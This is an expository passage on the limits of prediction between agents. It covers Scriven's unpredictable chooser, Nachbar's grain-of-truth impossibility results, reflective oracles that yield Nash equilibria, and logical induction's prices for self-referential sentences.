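So far, the sequences that defeat a predictor have come from a builder or a rainmaker whose only purpose is to make it fail, but ordinary competition can produce them too. In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. A mismatcher who works out the matcher's choice and plays the opposite does the same thing as the builder, but does it to win the game.

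Suppose both players are programs, and each has a copy of the other. The obvious strategy is to run the other program and respond to its choice. If both do this, the matcher runs the mismatcher, which runs the matcher, and so on, and neither ever chooses.

Time limits end this regress. Suppose the matcher runs the mismatcher for up to 1,000 steps and plays heads if it has no answer by then. The mismatcher runs the matcher in the same way, but with a limit of a million steps. After 1,000 steps, the mismatcher that the matcher is simulating is still simulating the matcher. The matcher therefore has no answer and plays heads. Its computation takes only slightly more than 1,000 steps, so the mismatcher can run it to the end, find that it plays heads, and play tails. If we swap the limits, the matcher wins. If the limits are equal, both programs run out of time and play heads, and the matcher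 wins only because they have the same default.

### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that contests like this limit what psychology can predict. He began with predictions that defeat themselves. For example, when an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record, the driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, even though it never announces this prediction, and may drive more carefully as a result.

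Scriven then considered people who work out a secret prediction for themselves. His proof has three conditions:

- The chooser decides rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
- Proving the predictor wrong matters more to the chooser than any difference between the options.
- The chooser knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out its consequences before having to choose.

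If the predictor's information implied that the chooser would take a certain option, the chooser would work this out and take a different one. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain a falsehood or imply nothing about which option the chooser will take. He added that a programmer could easily make a computer meet the same conditions, so the result does not depend on anything special about people. He also thought the result was compatible with exact laws of behaviour, because we might be able to explain a choice fully afterwards even if we could not have predicted it.

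One objection is that the proof assumes too much freedom. If we knew everything about a person, perhaps that person could not do the opposite of what we predicted. Scriven proposed an experiment to answer this. Someone guesses at random whether the subject will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the subject turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of being the prediction an all-knowing psychologist would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that the subject has never defied such a prediction is about one in a thousand.

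### Can both sides have enough time?

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof takes for granted that some pair of time limits would let both the predictor and the chooser finish their calculations. Scriven gives the chooser enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the predictor must have enough time as well, or its failure shows only that this particular predictor was too slow. The time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can have enough.

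They suggest that the assumption is easy to miss because "both sides can have enough time" is ambiguous. For any chooser, there could be a predictor with enough time to predict it, and for any predictor, there could be a chooser with enough time to evade it. Neither implies that a predictor and a chooser could both have enough time against each other. Similarly, every total predictor fails on some computable sequence, but no computable sequence defeats every total predictor.

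Suppose one program must predict another's choice, while the other must work out that prediction and choose differently. We can prove that they cannot both succeed, because the choice would have to both match the prediction and differ from it. This holds even if the programs use shortcuts to avoid simulating each other step by step.

Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser with no deadline, who can keep calculating until the predictor has finished. No predictor with a fixed time limit could predict this chooser. But if the chooser has no time limit, the predictor may have none either, and then neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson reject this version because they do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

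The two programs playing matching pennies show where Scriven's proof goes wrong. Their texts and time limits determine that the matcher will play heads and the mismatcher tails, so the information does imply the mismatcher's choice, but the matcher runs out of time before it can deduce it. A third program with a higher time limit could predict the choice correctly. Scriven considered such observers and argued that they too would fail if the chooser wanted to evade them and knew what they knew. But the chooser would again need enough time to repeat their calculations.

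Scriven's argument shows that for any predictor with a time limit, there could be a chooser it cannot predict. Lewis and Richardson accept this conclusion, but it is weaker than Scriven's claim that some people's choices are unpredictable in principle.

### An agent inside the world it predicts

An agent is embedded if it is part of the world it has to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for this idea and contrasts it with the standard theory of learning from rewards, which treats the agent's way of choosing actions as separate from its environment.

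The diagonal construction limits what an embedded agent can learn. Suppose the agent's total predictor is a program a million bits long. Its world could contain a machine that runs a copy of this program and always does the opposite of what the program predicts. As in the proof of Legg's lower bound, describing the machine's behaviour takes only a fixed number of extra bits, perhaps 1,000,200 in all. The agent therefore cannot learn every world of about its own complexity. The machine also needs hardly any more time than the agent.

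A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Many guarantees for Bayesian learners, including convergence to the true probabilities, depend on this condition. A computable Bayesian agent cannot meet it in a world that inverts the agent's predictions, for the same reason that no program can calculate the universal mixture. If the agent gave that world any positive weight, its total log loss there would be bounded, but the loss grows without limit. Adding the missing hypothesis does not help, because it changes the predictor, and another world inverts the new predictions.

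Realizability is also doubtful in worlds where nothing inverts the agent's predictions. Suppose an agent tried to predict the world by simulating all of it in detail, as fast as it happens. The world includes the agent's own computer, so in each second the computer would have to reproduce everything it does in that second, along with everything else that happens. It would have to do more in a second than it actually does.

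This does not prevent useful prediction, because many events can be predicted without simulating every detail. An astronomer, for example, can predict an eclipse without simulating every atom of the moon. But an embedded agent cannot assume that any hypothesis it has time to run describes its world completely and correctly. One response is to use hypotheses that describe only some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

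Agents that act to gain rewards face the same difficulty. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. An environment could run a copy of the agent's program on the history so far and reward only the action it does not choose. The agent would never receive a reward, although a program that always did the opposite would receive one every time. So no computable agent that always chooses an action can come close to the best possible reward in every computable environment. Choosing at random helps, but an environment that rewards the less probable action still limits the agent to at most about half of the available rewards.

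### The grain-of-truth problem

When several agents learn about one another, each is part of the world that the others have to predict. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players play the same game round after round. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, after any record of past play. A player's best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that player's beliefs, usually with later rounds counting for less. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. The only Nash equilibrium of repeated matching pennies is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round.

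In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. If the players also choose best responses, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

But each player's actual strategy depends on its prior, because the player chooses a best response to that prior. The grain-of-truth problem is therefore to find a reasonably large class of strategies that includes the best responses to priors over that same class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, in which each player considers only the strategy that the other is using and so has nothing to learn.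 They also offer a much more general solution using an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a simple example of how the condition can fail. In matching pennies, suppose each player believes that the other is using one of three strategies (always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every round) and gives each a positive probability. These beliefs would let a player learn to predict any of the three strategies, but none of the three is a best response to them. A best response has to use what the player learns. For example, the matcher could choose either side in the first round and then keep playing whichever side the mismatcher showed first.

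Suppose both players follow this kind of plan and both play heads in the first round. The matcher then plays heads in every later round, expecting more heads. The mismatcher also expects more heads, and so plays tails in every later round. After two rounds the matcher has seen heads and then tails, which rules out both constant strategies. The matcher is then certain that the mismatcher is tossing a fair coin, and so has no reason to stop playing heads. The matcher loses every round after the first and can only attribute the losses to chance. Both players have chosen best responses to their beliefs, but each is using a strategy that the other had ruled out from the start.

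### Why more hypotheses do not help

Nachbar proved that adding more strategies to the players' beliefs does not solve the problem, as long as the set of strategies they consider is what he calls neutral. This means roughly that:

- The set does not depend on the payoffs.
- It treats the two players alike and gives no action a special role.
- It includes trivial variants of its members, such as a strategy that plays tails wherever another plays heads.
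- Giving a player more actions does not remove any strategies.
- For every strategy that randomises, it includes a strategy without randomness that always plays one of the actions the first might have played.

In matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs can then satisfy two conditions at once for both players: that the players would learn to predict each other whenever both used strategies in the set, and that each player has a best response in the set. If the players care little enough about future rounds, the same is true of every two-player game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better).

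The proof is another version of the diagonal argument. Because the set is neutral, it includes, for any strategy without randomness that the matcher might use, a mismatcher strategy that plays the opposite side in every round. The matcher would always lose to this opponent. A matcher whose beliefs allowed them to learn to predict it would eventually foresee the losses and do better by switching to coin tosses. The original strategy is therefore not a best response to those beliefs.

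Randomising does not avoid this. A randomised strategy can be a best response only if every choice it might make is also part of a best response. The set includes a deterministic version of it, which would then have to be a best response too, and the argument has just ruled that out.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls the opposite strategy an "evil twin" and replaces the theorem's neutrality condition with a weaker one. This later version also covers players who randomise and accept slightly less than the best possible payoff, so the problem remains even without perfect optimisation.

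We can apply the theorem to the set of all computable strategies. There are countably many of these, so a player can give each one positive probability and would then learn to predict any opponent who used one. But no program can carry out a best response to these beliefs. Similarly, the universal mixture over computable measures predicts everything in its class but does not belong to that class. If both players give positive probability only to computable strategies and then choose best responses, each uses a strategy to which the other gave zero probability. Nachbar (1997), the published version of the 1996 paper, describes the general result in this way.

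Nachbar says only that failure to learn cannot be ruled out, and the theorem does not show that learning will fail in a particular game. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the theorem's condition is stronger than learning requires, because players need to be able to predict only the optimal strategies in the set, not all of them. He shows that this weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games, such as a version of matching pennies in which both players win when the coins match. In such a game, neither player gains from doing the opposite of what the other expects.

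### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome, but make no assumption about which strategies the players consider or how they learn. In their example, the players win and lose small treats instead of money. If both coins show heads, the matcher gets an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If the coins differ, the mismatcher gets a Coke or a bag of chips. A random draw before the first round fixes how much each player values each result, and the other player never sees these values.

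Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. A player then has a reason to toss a coin only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose the mismatcher values the coke at 1 and the chips at 0.9, and every loss at −1. The coke is the prize for playing tails against heads, and the chips are the prize for playing heads against tails. If the matcher plays heads with probability $q$, the two choices are equally good when

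$$-q+0.9(1-q)=q-(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be exactly 19/39, or about 48.7 percent. If the mismatcher's forecast is even slightly higher, playing tails is better, and if it is slightly lower, playing heads is better.

The forecast depends only on the record of play. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible records, so the mismatcher could have made only finitely many different forecasts. Since the values come from a continuous range, the probability that one of these forecasts would make the mismatcher exactly indifferent is zero. This holds for every round, so with probability 1 neither player ever has a reason to randomise.

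Each player therefore chooses one side with certainty in every round. If both forecasts were nearly correct, the matcher would match the mismatcher's choice and the mismatcher would avoid the matcher's. Both cannot happen, so at least one player's forecast is badly wrong in every round.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they may accept a loss now for later gains. Foster and Young prove that the conclusion still holds for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions, provided that the random differences in payoffs are small and the players give later rounds less weight. With probability 1, at least one player's average squared forecasting error does not tend to zero, and play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium. If both players did predict well, neither could expect to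 gain much, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. This would again require an exact balance between payoffs, which has probability zero.

The proof assumes that players always take the better option, however small the advantage, so it does not apply to players who toss a coin when two options are nearly equal. Nachbar's later theorem supports the result and allows slightly imperfect choices, but it requires the players to consider a sufficiently varied set of strategies.

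Play can also be regular on average even when the players fail to predict individual rounds. In matching pennies, a player using fictitious play forecasts that the other will play heads as often as in the past, then chooses the better response. If both players do this, their frequencies approach those of the Nash equilibrium, although neither chooses at random. When every win is worth the same, their forecasts approach 50 percent. Nachbar notes that in some games with more actions or players, this method leads to cycles that are obvious to an observer but that the players never detect.

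### Does this happen in the agent's own world?

The diagonal theorem shows that some possible world defeats any given computable agent, but it does not show that the agent lives in such a world. For every guess to be wrong, what happens in the world must depend on the agent's predictions, and something in the world must be able to find out those predictions in time to respond.

Most physical systems do not meet the first condition. A comet does not change course because an astronomer has predicted its return. But people can act on the prediction, and Scriven notes that they might intercept the comet and destroy it.

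Elections can meet all three conditions even when nobody is trying to prove the forecaster wrong. Suppose 54 percent of voters support a candidate, but some of these supporters, 8 percent of all voters, will switch to the other side if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Any published forecast above 50 percent then reduces the candidate's vote to 46 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 54 percent, so no forecast is correct. Scriven used this kind of case against Herbert Simon's argument that public predictions of group behaviour can be accurate. Simon's argument, like Grunberg and Modigliani's, requires the outcome to change continuously with the forecast, but here the outcome jumps at 50 percent.

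Competitors have a more direct reason to defeat predictions. Scriven mentions card games, business and war as common settings where surprising an opponent can matter more than a choice's other merits. A competitor may also have good access to the predictor. Meulemans and colleagues note that several AI agents may be copies of the same base model, in which case each could in principle run the others' program. A learner without a copy can still infer an opponent's program from the opponent's past choices, as the players in Hibbard's prediction game do.

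A competitor with access to a predictor's program also needs enough time to simulate it. Two identical programs with the same deadline cannot both simulate each other to the end. A competitor that runs faster or moves later can finish its simulation, but it may then face an even faster opponent. A predictor that cannot finish simulating its opponent can still limit its losses by choosing at random, as long as the opponent does not see the choice before making its own.

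Foster and Young show that prediction can also fail when no player has a copy of another's program or more computing time than another. Their players see only past actions and aim only to do well for themselves. The failure is less complete, because one player may predict well while the other predicts badly. The players must also calculate perfect best responses, which no program can do in general.

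## Can agents hold consistent beliefs about one another?

Two players who each have the other's program cannot both simulate each other to the end, and players who learn from experience often choose strategies that their opponents had ruled out. Consistent beliefs are still possible if we drop one of the assumptions behind these results. One approach gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that predicts other programs and answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. Another, logical induction, uses an ordinary program, but its forecasts only have to pass tests that cannot detect arbitrarily small differences in probability.

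### What a reflective oracle answers

A program that uses a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict other programs that use the same oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) therefore introduced a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. I will call a program an oracle machine if it can toss coins and consult this device.

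A query names an oracle machine $M$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than $p$, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer either way, and it may choose at random.

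The oracle draws each random answer independently, so two machines that ask the same question can get different answers.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half. The machine outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

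- If $1-a>\tfrac12$, the oracle must always answer yes. Then $a=1$, so the machine never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-a<\tfrac12$, the oracle must always answer no. Then $a=0$, so the machine always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If $1-a=\tfrac12$, the oracle may answer at random, and $a=\tfrac12$ is consistent.

To be consistent, the machine must therefore output 1 with probability 50 percent. If its query tests for a probability above 80 percent instead, the same reasoning shows that it must output 1 with probability 80 percent.

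The diagonal argument assumes that a predictor always gives the same answer to a given question, so another program can obtain the answer and contradict it. A reflective oracle's answers can instead be random. A machine can still contradict the answer it receives, but it cannot make the oracle's probabilities wrong. The machine's individual outputs remain unpredictable, even to other machines with the same oracle, which can predict only that each output is a fair coin toss.

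The rules also cover machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.3 and no for any $p$ above 0.5. Between those values, it can use a cutoff such as 0.4. It then answers as if the machine output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

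### Why a consistent oracle exists

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a fixed-point argument to prove that there is an oracle that follows these rules for all queries at once. This is not obvious, because each answer can affect the behaviour of infinitely many other machines.

A table can give each query a probability of the answer yes, and each machine a probability of outputting 1. We can revise the table one computation step at a time. If a machine's next step is a coin toss, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two resulting states. If its next step is a query, the average is weighted by the probability of each answer. For a query about whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the new entry is 1 if the machine's probability exceeds $p$, 0 if it is lower, and any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A table that this procedure can leave unchanged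 describes a reflective oracle.

The revision jumps where a machine's probability equals $p$, and a reaction with a jump may have no fixed point. But the oracle can randomise at the jump, which allows every value in between. For example, let $v$ be the table's entry for the machine that does the opposite of the answer. The machine's revised probability of outputting 1 is 1 if $v$ is below one half, 0 if $v$ is above it, and anything from 0 to 1 if $v$ is exactly one half. On a graph, the jump becomes a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at one half, so one half is a fixed point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers reactions of this kind, and a version by Ky Fan extends it to tables with infinitely many entries.

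Fallenstein and co-authors show that reflective oracles are closely related to Nash equilibria, which rest on the same mathematics. Suppose two players in matching pennies each ask the oracle which side has the higher expected payoff, and play that side. If the mismatcher were more likely to play heads, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out the mismatcher being more likely to play tails, so the mismatcher must play each side half the time. A similar argument applies to the matcher. More generally, players who use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

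### A class that contains its own best responses

Before reflective oracles, researchers had found only small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses, as the grain-of-truth problem requires. One such class is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A best response to uncertainty about these strategies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if the class also includes the strategy of copying the other player's last move, the best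 response may lie outside the class.

Their solution is the class of all strategies that an oracle machine can carry out. It contains its own best responses for two reasons.

First, an oracle machine can calculate a weighted average of the whole class. Its list can include every oracle machine, because the oracle fills in the missing probability of any that get stuck, whereas no ordinary program can list the programs that always halt. To find a machine's probability of outputting 1 without running it, another machine can query the oracle on whether that probability exceeds one half, then one quarter or three quarters, halving the range each time. A machine that averages these probabilities is itself on the list, unlike the universal mixture over computable measures, which lies outside the class it averages.

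The second reason is that an oracle machine can choose a best response to this average. It can calculate the expected payoff of each action to any accuracy, as long as later rounds count for less. This is not enough when two actions are exactly or almost equally good, because the calculation may never show which is better. The player therefore asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability

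$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1\big),$$

where $V$ is the expected payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above one half exactly when heads is better. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then a best response.

The builder writes whichever bit a predictor gives the lower probability. Suppose the predictor is the average over all oracle machines, and the builder uses the oracle to find that bit. The builder is then an oracle machine itself, so it has positive weight in the average. If this weight is $2^{-20}$, the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures limits the expected sum of the squared errors in the predictor's probabilities to 20. Whenever the predictor gives one bit a higher probability, the builder writes the other with certainty, which makes a squared error of more than one quarter, so this happens fewer than 80 times on average.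 From some point on, the predictor must give each bit a probability of exactly one half, and the builder's bits become more and more like tosses of a fair coin. A computable Bayesian predictor could not give such a builder any positive weight without contradiction.

### When these players meet

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor later proved stronger results about this class. They say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, in which the players know the rules and payoffs of a repeated game but not each other's strategies. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the class includes every computable strategy, whichever reflective oracle the players use. Each player starts with a prior that gives some weight to every strategy in the class, then chooses best responses. With probability 1, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to play under an approximate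 Nash equilibrium, in which any player could gain at most a small amount by changing strategy.

In matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds end up playing almost as if they were tossing fair coins. The definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require this, since such a player always has a deterministic best response. But in this class, the oracle's random answers make the players' choices random when two actions are equally good.

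Nachbar's theorem does not rule out this result, although it appears to, because it applies only to classes that include a deterministic version of every strategy that randomises. Wyeth and colleagues show by a diagonal argument that their class does not include all of these. They number the oracle machines and construct a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what machine $t$ would do and then does the opposite. If machine $t$ is a deterministic strategy, it plays an action in round $t$ that the new strategy would never play. So no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate the new one in every round.

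Foster and Young's impossibility result also does not apply, because they draw each player's payoffs from a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues assume computable payoffs, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two expected payoffs exactly equal. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing one. The theorem of Wyeth and colleagues therefore does not cover the players that Foster and Young describe.

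Bayesian players can also fail if they do not know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, and each player could do better with a different plan. But under its prior, each is almost certain that any departure from its plan will lead to zero reward forever. Neither ever tries one, so they don't discover their mistake, even though both priors give positive weight to the truth.

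Thompson sampling avoids this by making players explore. Each player draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while before drawing again. Leike and colleagues showed that in any computable game, if all players do this, the probability that a given player's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1. The players need not know the rules at first, or even that other players exist. They may still have wrong beliefs about how others would respond to actions that nobody takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, also presents this solution.

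### What the oracle costs

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a machine could use it to calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle says yes to the question "does this machine output 1 with probability above one half?" The machine could then output 0 if the result was above one half and 1 otherwise. Because the machine uses no randomness, the oracle would have to give the correct answer with certainty. This is a contradiction, since the machine always does the opposite of what the oracle answers.

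Some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of its answers that converge to the right values. Leike and colleagues construct one by search. At stage $k$, the program has a table of approximate answers to the first $k$ queries. It runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps and keeps the table if it finds no contradiction. It then tries to extend the table to one more query with greater precision. If no extension passes the test, the program goes back and changes an earlier answer. Because each stage has only finitely many options and a consistent oracle exists, the program eventually stops changing any given answer, but there is no general way to know when it has stopped.

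This oracle is too weak to decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate the oracle's own probabilities and contradict them as before.

Leike and colleagues see limit-computability as a reason to expect that their theory could lead to practical methods. But a player in a real game has to move by a deadline, so it must stop the search while its answers may still change. If a program decides when to stop, Sterkenburg's objection to computable approximations of Solomonoff induction also applies, and another program can defeat the resulting strategy.

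The players must also share an oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and avoid a crash only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle could lead both to keep left, and another could lead both to keep right. Both oracles are consistent, but drivers using different ones could crash while each was certain of passing safely. Drivers who share an oracle have already agreed on an equilibrium.

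Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. The assumption matters less when the other players use computable strategies, because the class includes those strategies under every reflective oracle.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far predict their surroundings and then choose an action, but an agent could also predict its own actions. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent that chooses its next action by comparing expected rewards, but predicts its later actions instead of planning them. For its beliefs to be consistent, its actual strategy must be among the strategies it considers possible for itself. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles provide a class of strategies that meets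 this condition.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this idea to agents that interact. Each of their agents has hypotheses about whole "universes", which include the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents. An agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about what the others will do. If two agents are copies of the same program, each can expect the other to act as it does.

This changes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other copy does, defecting gains 1 more. Causal decision theory, which Fallenstein and colleagues used for their agents, compares what each action would cause, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory instead compares the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it has taken each action.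 If the copies always act alike, cooperating means getting 2 and defecting means getting 1, so it recommends cooperating. With these payoffs, it recommends cooperating even between inexact copies if the agent believes there is more than a 75 percent chance that the other will make the same choice, whichever choice that is.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning follows naturally from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two copies of a million-bit program has a much shorter description than one with two unrelated programs of the same length. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other.

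They define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a state in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal about others. Their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, provided that the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. The result is limited because an agent that always defects gets little evidence about what would have happened if it had cooperated. Supporters of causal decision theory would also object that one copy of an agent choosing to cooperate does not cause the other copy to cooperate, however similar the two are.

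Self-prediction offers no new way around the diagonal argument. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to ensure that the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. An agent that tried to do the opposite of what it predicted would still find its own action unpredictable.

### Logical induction

Without an oracle, an agent that knows another agent's program may not have time to run it. It is then uncertain about the result of a definite calculation, just as a person can be uncertain whether a distant digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of a fact to be certain of all its logical consequences.

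*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will output, and improves them from day to day. The program has access to a slower process that keeps proving theorems, and is designed to assign good probabilities before the proofs arrive.

The method treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is fast if the time needed to work it out for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

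A trader's orders may depend on today's prices, but only continuously. A trader can't switch from buying a hundred shares to selling a hundred the moment the price reaches 50 cents. It has to reduce its purchases gradually to zero as the price approaches the point where it starts to sell.

This restriction lets a program find suitable prices. With one sentence and one trader, the argument is the same as in defensive forecasting. The program chooses a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. If no such price exists, it chooses zero or one dollar, whichever prevents the trader from profiting.

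With many sentences, the prices are a fixed point in many dimensions. Consider a rule that raises the price of every sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of every sentence it sells, keeping each price between zero and one dollar. At a fixed point, the rule changes no price. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, or one dollar in total. It handles all the fast traders at once by combining their orders into those of a single trader, with limits on how much each can lose.

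The resulting method is computable and deterministic. It can detect patterns among programs well before it could run them. For example, if a fast procedure lists programs that all halt, the price on day $n$ of the sentence "program $n$ halts" tends to one dollar, however long those programs take to run.

### A sentence about its own price

Since a logical inductor is a program, a sentence can refer to the prices it assigns. For each day $n$, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a share in it is worth a dollar, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing.

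Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 21 cents per share. If it were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. A continuous strategy can do both by trading less as the price approaches 80 cents. The same argument works for any threshold $p$ between zero and one dollar.

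Once the price is very close to 80 cents, each sentence is true or false depending on whether the price is slightly below the threshold, but no fast, continuous trader can exploit the difference. The share of true sentences among the first $n$ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 percent, though the theorem does not guarantee that it settles there. If the share stayed above 85 percent forever, for example, a trader could make money by buying at about 80 cents every day.

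This is a weaker form of calibration than the tests that Oakes and Dawid used. With a threshold of 50 cents, the sentences behave like the weather in which it rains only when the forecast is below 50 percent, so the prices fail the high-low test. The prices also converge to one half, so the log loss is close to one bit per sentence and the inductor never learns the sequence.

The conclusion of the diagonal argument thus still holds under logical induction, but the standard of success changes so that a good forecast no longer has to survive tests that compare it exactly with a threshold. Which side of the threshold the price will fall on remains unpredictable. After the prices for day $n$ are out, anyone with enough computing power can calculate them precisely and determine whether the sentence was true. An opponent that can do this before it has to move can still defeat the forecasts every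 time.

A logical inductor's beliefs about itself are otherwise accurate. It learns to give the sentence "one of its prices lies between 30 and 40 cents today" a probability near 1 when the sentence is true and near 0 when it is false, except when that price is very close to 30 or 40 cents. Its current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects to give that sentence later.

A logical inductor does not trust its future beliefs in every case, and it should not. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when the inductor's probability for it next week is below 50%. If that probability turns out to be 50% or more, the sentence is false. The inductor learns this in advance, so it now assigns almost no probability to the sentence being true and next week's probability being that high. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version of self-trust in which the condition on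 the future probability takes effect gradually instead of at an exact threshold.

These results do not yet give a theory of how agents should act towards one another. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which questions to work on, and that it uses computing power inefficiently. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. An agent in a real contest could therefore lose for a very long time before its beliefs about its opponent became accurate.

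## Can a predictor learn part of a sequence it cannot predict in full?

A predictor can learn part of a sequence it cannot predict in full, but many methods that work on complete sequences do not guarantee this. For example, every even-numbered bit of a sequence might be 0, while an opponent who knows the predictor chooses the odd-numbered bits. If the predictor is total, the opponent can compute each odd guess and write the opposite bit. The predictor is wrong on every odd-numbered bit, but it could still be right on every even-numbered one.

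*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives a practical reason to study sequences that can be predicted only in part. Suppose a program sees images of characters and must name each one before learning the right answer, so that its data alternate between images and names. A fairly simple rule may connect each name to its image, even if no computable rule determines which images appear.

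### How a Bayesian can lose a true pattern

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every bit, so its errors on the odd bits count against it even if it is right about all the even ones. Suppose a Bayesian starts with equal weights on two hypotheses:

- Every bit is a fair coin toss.
- Every even bit is 0, and every odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9.

The Bayesian always gives a 1 at an odd place a probability above one half, so the opponent writes 0 there. The second hypothesis gives that 0 a probability of 0.1, against 0.5 under the first, so its weight relative to the first falls to a fifth of what it was. That relative weight doubles at the even bit, but over each pair of bits it is multiplied by 0.4. The Bayesian's probabilities for a 0 at the first three even places are about 58, 54 and 52 percent, and they keep falling towards 50 percent.

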